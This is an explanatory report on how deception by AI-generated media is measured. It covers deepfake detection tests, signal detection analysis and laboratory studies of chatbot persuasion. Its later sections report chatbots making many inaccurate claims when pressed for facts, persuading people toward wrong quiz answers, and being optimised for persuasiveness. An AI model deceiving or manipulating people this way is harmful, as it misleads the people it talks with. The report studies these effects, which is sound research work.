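# Measuring Real-World Deception from AI-Generated Media

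## What counts as deception by AI-generated media, and how it can be measured

AI-generated media are images, video, audio or text that a generative AI model has made or substantially altered. They include face-swapped videos, cloned voices on the telephone, synthetic news photographs and emails written by a language model. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) traces the word "deepfake", which came from the face-swapped videos, to a Reddit user in 2017. Much of this material is advertising, art or jokes. Some of it leads people to believe false things, for example that a relative is in jail and needs bail money, that a politician said something they never said, or that a bridge has collapsed.

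Researchers, platforms, police forces and AI companies all publish figures on deception by AI-generated media, but they measure very different things. The press may cite online quiz scores, counts of labelled posts, numbers of shares or sums of stolen money as evidence of how many people AI deceives. Most of the controlled evidence comes from online experiments in which paid participants view media chosen by the researchers.

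### A photograph of a bridge

After a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, in north-west England, in early December 2025, a fake picture, probably made with AI, spread on social media. It showed a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, and 32 services ran late (1News, *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*, 2025).

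One person who saw the AI-generated image of a collapsed bridge might have noticed that the masonry looked wrong and not believed it. Another might have believed it but done nothing differently as a result. Network Rail could have acted without believing it, because an operator that gives a bridge a one-in-fifty chance of being broken will still stop the trains. In *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates*, Abo Marq (2025) wrote both that the authorities suspended services "as a precaution" and that Network Rail fell for a hoax. The action and the loss are on record, but whether Network Rail believed the image is unknown.

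### Deception, persuasion and manipulation

Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* describes "deceive" as a success verb, meaning that an attempt counts as deception only if a false belief results. Fakes that fool nobody are therefore not deceptions, however many there are.

Philosophers disagree about whether deception has to be intentional. Many think it does, and use "mislead" for the wider sense that includes unintentional cases. The wider sense is more practical for measurement. Someone who sincerely reposts the bridge picture deceives nobody on the strict view, but their followers end up with the same false belief, and researchers can't tell from a repost what the person intended. Philosophers also discuss cases that a careless measure would miss. A true statement can deceive if it implies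 something false, and so can a genuine photograph with the wrong caption. On some definitions, a person also deceives by sustaining a false belief that the victim would otherwise have dropped, which a questionnaire given before and after would miss because the victim's belief doesn't change.

The subject of the false belief also matters. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact, in *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets*, found strong evidence that AI had made or edited two pictures of earthquake damage that British news outlets published. Readers who took the pictures for real photographs were mistaken, but they still correctly believed that there had been an earthquake. Researchers who asked these readers whether the pictures were real or AI would count them as fooled, while researchers who asked what happened in Afghanistan might not.

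Persuasion is broader and includes any influence that changes a person's beliefs or actions, by true or false means. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, though its boundaries are less settled than this definition suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main theories into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, and as pressure, and each fits some ordinary cases poorly. For example, if manipulation has to be hidden, guilt trips and nagging do not count, though most people would say they do.

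Studies differ on how deception relates to persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats deception as a type of manipulation and manipulation as a type of persuasion. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) treats deception and persuasion as separate categories, because a persuader acts as though the claim is true and a deceiver does not. It also defines belief by behaviour, so an agent believes something if it acts differently depending on whether that thing is true. This definition is convenient for software, whose beliefs nobody can inspect, but applying it to people risks mistaking caution for belief, as the stopped trains show.

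The nested version fits most of the evidence better. A chatbot that uses accurate figures to convince a saver to move her pension has persuaded her. If it rushes her with an invented deadline, it has manipulated her, and if she believes the deadline is real, it has also deceived her. Researchers who record only whether she moved the money cannot tell which of these happened.

Some AI-generated media causes harm without deceiving anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international panel of experts, gives the example of synthetic child sexual abuse material, which does harm even when everyone knows it is synthetic. Better detection would not prevent this harm, and measures of deception do not apply to it.

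### From a model's ability to a loss

It takes six steps for a model's ability to produce a convincing fake to result in a loss. Someone makes an item with the model, someone distributes it, and a person notices it, believes it, and acts on the belief, which causes a loss. Researchers call the third step exposure, meaning that the person actually encountered the item rather than merely having access to it.

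Earlier accounts cover parts of this sequence. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a 2023 report on AI propaganda, describes four stages: building the model, getting access to it, spreading its output, and forming beliefs. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) borrow a shorter scheme from the political scientist John Zaller, in which a voter must receive a message before accepting it. They criticize earlier research for studying acceptance and skipping reception. Campaigns spend heavily just to get voters' attention, while experimenters get it by paying participants a fee.

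Neither scheme extends to actual losses, and an attack can still fail at a late stage. Ho and colleagues describe an attempted fraud in which someone impersonated a Ferrari executive. The fake reached its target, who ended the attempt by asking a question that only the real executive could have answered. The sequence of stages is also not strict, since Network Rail may have gone from noticing a fake to acting on it without believing it.

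Each way of measuring opens a window on some of the steps.

| Method | What researchers record | Steps they can see | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory detection test | How often participants tell real items from AI-made ones | Belief, about an item's origin only | Whether anyone would have met the item or looked at it closely |
| Laboratory persuasion test | Change in a stated belief or a small choice after a message | Belief, sometimes action | Distribution, ordinary attention, real losses |
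| Platform and company records | Items and accounts that staff or users have identified | Making and distribution | Fakes nobody caught, and what viewers thought |
| Engagement counts | Views, likes, shares and comments | Distribution and some noticing | Why people reacted |
| Surveys | What people remember seeing or say they believe | Noticing and belief, from memory | Fakes that people never recognised as fakes |
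| Field experiments | What people do in ordinary life after random assignment to a message or none | Often noticing, belief and action | Serious losses, which no ethics board would allow |
| Loss statistics | Money or other damage that victims report | Loss | Unreported cases, and whether AI made the difference |

Surveys and platform records tend to miss the most convincing fakes. A survey respondent who was completely deceived by a deepfake will honestly answer that she has never seen one, and the best fakes are the most likely to escape moderators. Loss statistics start with a known harm, but investigators then have to find out what the victim saw and whether it was AI-generated.

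Simulation is another way to follow an item through several steps. *IO Factory* (2026) runs AI-driven campaigns from start to finish on a simulated social platform. It records which simulated civilians each item reached and how their attitudes changed relative to a matched baseline. The rules of the simulation determine what these civilians believe, so the results do not estimate real-world persuasion, as the paper states.

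### Treatment effects and proxies

Some people who believe a false claim after seeing a fake would have believed it anyway. Experimenters handle this by giving the message to one randomly chosen group and withholding it from another. The treatment effect is the average difference between them:

treatment effect = average outcome with the message − average outcome without it

Suppose that 40% of people who saw the bridge picture said the bridge was damaged, and so did 10% of comparable people who had not seen the picture, because they had felt the tremor and assumed it caused damage. The picture's effect is then 30 percentage points. Reporting that the picture deceived 40% of viewers would overstate its effect by a third.

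The measured effect depends a good deal on what the comparison group sees. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues showed the comparison group a video unrelated to immigration, while other participants either watched a person argue for a pro-immigration policy or discussed it with a chatbot. Comparing the chatbot group with the comparison group measures the chatbot's effect relative to seeing nothing relevant. Akbulut and colleagues gave their comparison group cards to flip over, which also argued for one side. They therefore measured the effect of a conversation relative to one-sided reading. This is a harder standard, so an equally persuasive model could show a smaller effect.

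Researchers often cannot observe the outcome they care about, or could observe it only by hurting someone, so they use a proxy that is easier to count. Shares are a common proxy for belief, but a poor one when people share a picture to mock it. Akbulut and colleagues needed a proxy for harm because seriously harming participants would have been unethical. In their public policy task, participants could give part of a small bonus to a civic organisation that the researchers had invented. This measured a real choice, but the possible loss was far smaller than losing one's savings.

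### Two ways a good study can mislead

A study can be carefully run and still say little about deception in the world.

A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is named after. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model on this ground because it relied mainly on raters' opinions of how persuasive a message was, and raters can admire an argument without changing their minds. Akbulut and colleagues address the same problem in their own work by calling their outcome "persuasive" efficacy, where efficacy means how often the model's attempts succeed, because a participant may have changed her mind for good reasons. Ho and colleagues raise a related concern about detection software, which they call consequential validity. A detector can correctly identify every fake video call and still prevent no fraud if the warning arrives after the money is transferred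 or the victim ignores it.

External validity is how far a result holds for other people, settings and times. Participants in a detection test know that some items are fake, while someone scrolling on a phone in a queue isn't thinking about that. A result about last year's image generators may not hold for this year's. Starace and colleagues single out ecological validity, the part of external validity that concerns real-world settings.

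Measured performance may not carry over to a setting with a different base rate, the share of items that really are fake, even if nothing else changes. Ho and colleagues give a hypothetical case of 100,000 interactions, of which 100 are attacks. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate interactions through will stop 90 attacks and interrupt 999 legitimate interactions, about eleven false alarms for each success. If 1,000 of the interactions are attacks, the same defence, with the same accuracy on attacks and on legitimate interactions, raises roughly one false alarm per success.

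Control and realism are hard to achieve together, and Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off in their own design. Their participants typed to a model that did the persuading itself. The study did not test what happens when a person uses a model to make a deceptive picture, recording or post, which is a large part of this report's subject. Its findings about chatbots therefore cannot simply be applied to a fake photograph of a bridge.

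### What an ordinary fake would have done

A treatment effect usually compares a fake with no fake, which is often the wrong comparison for judging what AI has changed. Forgers had photo editors before they had image generators, and the easiest method is still to repost an old photograph of one disaster as if it showed another. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* similarly points out that propaganda campaigns do not need AI models to succeed.

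The better comparison is with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the AI-generated item, including the use of an ordinary fake in its place:

added harm = harm with the AI-generated item − harm in the counterfactual

In the bridge hoax, AI added nothing to the delays if the hoaxer would otherwise have posted an edited photograph and Network Rail would still have stopped the trains. But if the hoaxer lacked the skill to edit a photograph and would not have bothered without AI, then AI added all of the delays. Since 32 trains were late in either case, that count can't show how much AI contributed. Counts of AI-made fakes have the same problem, because they can rise steeply while total deception stays flat if forgers are only changing tools.

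AI could add harm by making each fake more convincing, by making fakes so cheap that many more people produce them, or by allowing deception that was previously out of reach, such as a live phone conversation in a stranger's voice. An experiment that compares an AI-written message with a human-written one tests only whether AI makes each fake more convincing. Defences also need a baseline, because some frauds fail without any defence. Ho and colleagues would therefore credit a defence only with the attacks it stops beyond the number that fail in a comparison group with no defence.

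Victims may not care whether the same harm would have happened without AI, and for some decisions it does not matter. A railway that wants a faster way to check on a bridge should plan for every fake, whatever tool produced it. But a decision about AI models in particular, such as whether to restrict one, depends on the added harm, because that is what the restriction would prevent.

### When the laboratory number is large

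An experiment that finds a large effect shows only that the item tested changed its participants' beliefs by that much, compared with whatever the other group received, when they were paid to attend to it. Researchers must measure separately how many people would encounter such an item in ordinary life and what they would do next. This matters because AI developers test models before release, when laboratory results may be most of the evidence they have for setting safeguards.

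Laboratory experiments can overstate or understate real-world deception. They probably overstate it when they guarantee attention, remove competing sources and let people change their minds without consequences. They may understate it when a real deceiver has weeks to work on someone or can imitate the voice of that person's daughter. Average effects can also hide harm. A political campaign needs to persuade many people, but a fraudster can send ten thousand messages and profit from one reply. An experiment with a thousand participants would not detect an effect that small.

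## Laboratory tests of whether people can spot AI-generated media

The most common laboratory measure of deception by AI is the recognition test. Participants look at or listen to items, some real and some AI-generated, and decide which is which. The result is usually the percentage they classify correctly. The usual benchmark is 50%, which is about what guessing would give when half the items are fake.

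### How a test runs

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, ran a typical test in November 2025 with 973 American adults from an online recruitment service. The researchers made short videos of everyday scenes with three commercial generators (Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney) and matched each one with real footage of the same subject. They told participants that each video came from either an AI or a human. Participants first guessed how many of 18 videos they would classify correctly, then watched nine fakes and nine real clips in random order, without sound. Each clip looped while the participant classified it, rated their certainty and said how likely they would be to share it. The median participant finished in 13 minutes.

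Test designs vary. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, had 2,203 students rate 200 faces from 1 (fake) to 10 (real). Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran their voice test as an online game open to anyone, and players learned the right answer after every clip. Players got 67% right in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 rounds got 71%. Part of the overall score therefore probably reflects practice with feedback, which social media feeds don't provide.

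All these tests measure only what people believe about where an item came from, not what they believe about the events it shows.

### Recent scores

Participants in the video test by Xue and colleagues classified 62.5% of clips correctly. The lowest-scoring quarter overestimated their skill, expecting to get 59% right but getting 45%, while the top quarter underestimated theirs, expecting 64% but getting 82%.

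Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found a similar average, 60%, among 87 people who each judged 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips. Viewers recognised 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a text description. Only six clips came from Veo 3, so a different six might have given a rather different figure. In *FakeParts* (2025), which tested partly altered videos, 80 people scored 75.3%, and they found obvious changes of style easier to spot than subtle edits.

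For voices, Müller and Choong collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people on fakes from 138 speech systems. They were right 68.7% of the time overall, but caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, which are among the easiest for fraudsters to get. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested people on 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, and they scored below chance. A victim of an impersonation scam also has to decide who is speaking. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time. The listeners were right about 60% of the time when asked whether a voice was AI-generated.

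Scores vary most for still images. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, reports a score of 54% among 165 users. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants recognised 76% of the AI images and 74% of the real photographs. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of images. Pavão deliberately chose 120 difficult ones. In the other test, accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%, so a researcher could get almost any score in that range by choosing which images to show.

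How researchers select images can affect accuracy more than how new the generator is. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues used StyleGAN2, an older face generator, but discarded faces with visible flaws, and their students did no better than chance. This selection may be realistic, since forgers also discard their failures, but it makes scores from different years hard to compare. Participants in *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) classified 61.3% of images correctly, which falls between the two 2025 results. A 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, which Müller and Choong cite, found 55.5% accuracy across all media, but it predates the current generators.

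### Separating skill from suspicion

A participant who calls everything fake will catch every fake, so researchers use signal detection theory to separate skill from a tendency to answer "fake". They start with the hit rate, H, which is the share of fakes that the participant calls fake, and the false-alarm rate, F, which is the share of real items called fake.

The theory assumes that every item arouses some degree of suspicion, and that fakes arouse more on average. Plotted on a graph, the suspicion aroused by real items and by fakes forms two overlapping bell curves. The participant calls an item fake when suspicion passes a certain threshold. Two numbers describe the situation:

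d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and is zero for someone who cannot tell the items apart. The criterion, c, shows where the threshold lies, and is positive for someone reluctant to call things fake and negative for someone inclined to.

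A hypothetical viewer with H = 0.60 and F = 0.30 has a d' of 0.253 − (−0.524), or about 0.78, and a c of about 0.14. In a test with equal numbers of real and fake items, this viewer would score 65%, similar to the participants in recent video tests.

The values below come from applying the formulas to published rates. They differ slightly from averages of individual participants' scores, such as the average d' of 0.66 that Xue and colleagues report.

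| Test | Items | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* | Images | 76% | 26% | 1.35 | −0.03 |
| *Seeing is not always believing* | Images | 56% | 33% | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Müller and Choong | Voices | 71% | 36% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| 2021 study with the same game, from Müller and Choong | Voices | 73% | 27% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
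| Xue and colleagues | Video | 62% | 37% | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, all AI clips | Video | 57% | 36% | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, Veo 3 clips only | Video | 43% | 36% | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Müller and Choong found that listeners caught about as many fakes as in 2021 but doubted many more real recordings. They conclude that people have become more distrustful but no worse at hearing the signs of synthesis. But if listeners had become more suspicious with the same sensitivity, they would also have caught more fakes, about 80% at the new false-alarm rate instead of the 71% they did catch. So they also became worse at telling real recordings from fakes, though differences in the clips and players between the studies could account for some of the change.

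In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers called 57% of AI clips and 36% of real clips fake, so they answered "fake" a little less than half the time. These averages do not support the paper's claim that viewers, as in other work, have a general bias towards assuming that videos are synthetic. The bias does appear for real nature footage, which viewers called fake slightly more often than not.

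Training studies also need to report accuracy on fake and real media separately. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), participants who received advice did better on fakes and worse on real photographs, apparently because they called more images fake. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) notes the same side effect in other research on training. But *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans and found that they improved recognition of fakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in real images.

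### Ten fakes in a feed of a thousand

If the hypothetical viewer saw a feed of 1,000 clips, 10 of them fake, H = 0.60 would mean catching 6 of the fakes, and F = 0.30 would mean wrongly doubting 297 of the 990 real clips. Only 2% of the clips the viewer doubted would be fake, compared with two-thirds in a balanced test. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because someone who never doubted any clip would be right 99% of the time.

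However, hardly anyone doubts three in ten of the clips they scroll past. The example uses rates from a test in which researchers asked people to look for fakes, and being asked changes how people watch. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), which tracked the eye movements of 40 people, suggests that knowing a video might be AI-generated can turn passive viewing into an active search. According to *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, detection may be substantially lower when nothing has primed people to be suspicious.

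In the formulas, the viewer's criterion, c, rises. If d' stays at 0.78 but c goes from 0.14 to 1, H falls to about 0.27 and F to about 0.08. In the same feed, the viewer would miss 7 of the 10 fakes and doubt about 82 real clips. So the standard test probably overstates both how many fakes people catch and how much real material they doubt.

One way around the problem is not to mention fakes. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, one group watched five real videos and another watched four of the same videos and a deepfake. The researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual. The difference between the groups' answers shows how much a deepfake raises the chance that people notice a problem without being warned about fakes.

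The rarity of fakes probably has the same effect. Someone who expects one clip in a hundred to be fake has good reason to want stronger evidence before doubting a clip than someone who expects one in two, and so will miss more fakes. General distrust of real footage, which surveys measure more directly, would have the opposite effect.

Short attention probably reduces sensitivity itself. *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence* (Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, 2023) found that realistic viewing conditions significantly lowered detection. The size of the effect is less certain. In the experiments on faces and voices, participants saw each face for only 2.75 seconds and heard each voice once, yet still did better than chance. Pavão's users took an average of 7.3 seconds per answer and did barely better than chance. Failing to detect a fake also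 doesn't always mean being deceived by it, because a person may scroll past without taking it in.

Missing context mostly makes laboratory tests understate how well people can spot AI-generated media. Outside the laboratory, people can see who posted a clip, read the replies, check whether any news outlet has the story and ask other people. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum where users examine suspicious media together, suggests that groups may succeed where individuals fail. But context can also mislead people, as when a trusted friend posts a fake or a call in a cloned voice comes from what seems to be a relative's number. No recognition test includes this false reassurance.

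### When viewers recognise the fake and it still does damage

A test of whether people recognise deepfakes does not measure the harm deepfakes cause, however accurate the test is. In 2021, Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues ran an experiment on political deepfakes with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands (*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, 2026). According to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), some participants watched a genuine political speech and others watched a fake. The researchers surveyed them at the start, two days later, and three days after that. In the American fake, Nancy Pelosi appeared to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the Capitol. In the Dutch one, the moderate Christian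 Democrat Sybrand Buma appeared to give an anti-immigrant speech.

Viewers found the fakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinions of both politicians still fell. The drop was largest among people who had supported the politician beforehand. In the American experiment, seeing the video twice lowered opinions further without making the claims more believable. Fact-checks reduced belief further but did not restore viewers' opinions of the politicians. Most of the drop in opinion had faded by the end of the week. The Pelosi video did not make Americans more favourable to the riot.

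The fakes were fairly crude, with actors imitating the voices and statements wildly out of character. The results Petrova reports are also averages, so a minority who believed the video could account for some of the drop. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) looked specifically at people who knew the video was fake. In their first experiment, 75 participants were warned that a video was a deepfake before they watched a fictional official appear to admit taking a bribe. Of these, 52 said they believed it was fake, yet 28 of those 52 (54%) still relied on what the man said in it to conclude that he was guilty. Two further experiments gave similar shares, 45% and 50%. In a comparison group in the first experiment, slot-machine noise drowned out the confession, and only 12 of 100 participants concluded from the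 video that he was guilty.

These participants were judging an invented man and knew almost nothing about him beyond the video. Clark and Lewandowsky say they cannot rule out that some participants treated the video as part of the story rather than as evidence. That explanation would not apply to Pelosi, whom American viewers already knew.

*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), an earlier experiment with 1,187 people in the same two countries, found that viewers found deepfakes with plausible content more believable, but that implausible ones did more harm to the politician. It is less clear whether corrections help, but *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025) found that journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage.

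A viewer may know that Pelosi never said those words and still like her less afterwards. This harms her reputation, but it is not clearly deception, because the viewer has no false belief about the speech. A viewer can also be wrong about a video's origin without being harmed much. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026) describes an experiment at Utah Valley University in which 632 people watched a real or synthetic speaker argue about a fictional ballot measure. Almost 60% of those who saw a deepfake called it real, compared with half of those who saw a real video. The two groups' opinions changed by similar amounts, but each of the four videos had only about 158 viewers, too few to rule out a modest difference. The changes may have been similar because people can weigh an argument for a ballot measure without knowing whether the speaker exists.

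### Why spotting fakes is not the same as preventing deception

Ho and colleagues make a more general argument about fraud and impersonation. It concerns detection software, but most of it applies to human viewers too. A good test score shows that a detector can classify the clips in the test. To claim it works in practice, its makers must show that it works with new generators, compressed video and real telephone lines. To claim it prevents deception, they must also show that a correct classification leads someone to act differently in time. Even perfect detection may not do that, for example if the recipient has no way to check who is calling.

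Deception can also fail without anyone classifying the media as real or AI-generated. Ho and colleagues describe a 2026 case in Japan in which a suspected deepfake applicant for a remote job withdrew after the employer required attendance in person. Later checks linked the identity on the application to a real executive. Testing whether people could classify the interview recording would not have measured the effect of the in-person requirement, which stopped the attempt.

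They therefore propose testing whole scenarios, such as a call in which a supposed chief executive demands an urgent transfer. Each scenario has a decision point, the moment at which the recipient can do what the attacker wants. The attack prevention rate is the share of attacks in which the recipient never completes the action. The benign pass-through rate is the share of legitimate interactions that go ahead without unnecessary interruption. A third measure, the decision margin, captures timing:

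m = time of decision − time of intervention

A warning 20 seconds before the recipient could send the money has a margin of 20 seconds. A warning after the transfer has a negative margin and gets no credit, even if it is accurate. Researchers would measure what media detection contributes by running comparable scenarios with no automated defence, with media detection alone, with conversation analysis alone, and with both.

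The argument is convincing for a phone call that ends in a payment. It is weaker for a moderator who has to label a video, or for a forensic examiner, because their job is to classify the media, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. The alternative from Ho and colleagues is also still a proposal. They have not shown that annotators would agree on which conversations look deceptive, or that analysing conversations prevents more fraud than checking the media alone.

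Moving to scenarios would not remove the problem of primed participants either. They suggest, for example, that trained operators stage attacks on volunteers over ordinary communication channels, hidden among routine calls. The volunteers would have to consent, and knowing that a fake call may come would likely make them more careful.

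## Laboratory tests of how far AI changes beliefs and actions

Recognition tests measure where people think an item came from, while persuasion tests measure whether AI changes their minds about, for example, a policy, a candidate or an investment. Some persuasion tests also measure whether people then act on their new views. Nearly all the large persuasion tests use text conversations with a chatbot, so their results apply most directly to scams and propaganda conducted by chat, and only indirectly to fake pictures and recordings.

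### Measuring a change of mind

In the usual design, participants first rate how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign each person to a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement or to a control group, which might chat about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again, and the treatment effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings. The first rating makes the estimate more precise and lets researchers look separately at people who initially disagreed.

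Researchers usually report these effects in percentage points. An effect of 10 points means that the average rating was 10 points higher on the scale than it would otherwise have been. It does not mean that 10% of participants changed sides, since the same effect could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot.

The outcome is also rarely a false belief, so these studies measure deception only where they check what the chatbot said.

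### Facts, true and false

Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), has led three of the main research projects on this subject. The largest is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which the journal Science published in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points.

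Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, while a conversation with the same model moved them by about 9. The message is closer to what people see in a feed, so its smaller effect is more relevant to AI-written posts. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. That study was smaller than the experiments in *Science* and could easily have missed a three-point difference.

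Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a chatbot more persuasive. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were 1.6 points more persuasive. To train for persuasion, the researchers built a second model that predicted how far each possible reply would change the participant's mind, and had the chatbot send the one it rated highest out of at least 12. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two freely available models, and made the smaller one about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

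Of the eight prompts tested, the one that told the model to give facts and evidence had the largest effect, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that just said to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts that led to more checkable claims generally had larger effects, by about 0.3 points per extra claim.

Many of the extra claims were wrong. The researchers checked 466,769 claims with an AI system whose ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings, and it rated 81% of them accurate. But with the facts-and-evidence prompt, only 62% of claims by a later version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. The model would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, would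 be inaccurate. The average condition had 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

The false claims may not be what persuaded people. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, although this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims were also not associated with more persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. According to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, David Rand, a senior author, suspects that a model pressed for more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts inventing them. If he is right, the false claims are a by-product of the effort to persuade. They could still deceive people, but the experiments recorded participants' opinions on the policy, not whether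 they believed each claim.

Rand and other colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters about candidates in real elections (Lin and colleagues, *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, 2025). In the American experiment, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate by about 10 points.

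*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the effect was also large, in double digits, in a test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. One likely reason the effects varied in size is that Americans already knew a great deal about Trump and had less to learn about him from a chatbot than Massachusetts voters had about psychedelics.

Facts mattered here too, and the chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. The researchers had told the chatbots to stick to facts, and the chatbots' claims were mostly accurate, but those supporting right-leaning candidates were less accurate in all three countries.

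About a third of the American effect remained after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai. In the Science experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

### Chatbots against people

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) tested whether AI persuades better than people do. It used a quiz, whose answers are easier to call false than opinions on policy. While people took the quiz, either a chatbot or a human with a cash incentive tried to talk them into the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The chatbot, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was more persuasive in both directions. When it argued for wrong answers, quiz-takers scored worse and earned less money. This comes closer to measuring deception than the political experiments do, though someone can give an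 answer without believing it.

The humans in that experiment were ordinary online workers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with more skilled persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. One group of persuaders came from the top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another consisted of 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A third group worked for a British fundraising firm, where a typical member had held about 10,000 such conversations.

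| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised over eight hours against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their results improved so little that it could have been chance. The last row of the table compares them only with the AI in their own experiment. By that comparison, the AI led by 6.0 points before the coaching.

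The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. So the experiments don't show that AI argues better word for word. The advantage may largely disappear where people won't read 300-word replies, such as in text messages, though an AI could still hold far more conversations than a debater.

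Hackenburg and colleagues also found that participants largely failed to notice false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". People who heard inaccurate claims felt they had learned as much as people who heard accurate ones. Deception depends largely on false claims going unnoticed, and these results are evidence that they do in persuasive conversations.

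In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7p, while the AI increased it by about 21p.

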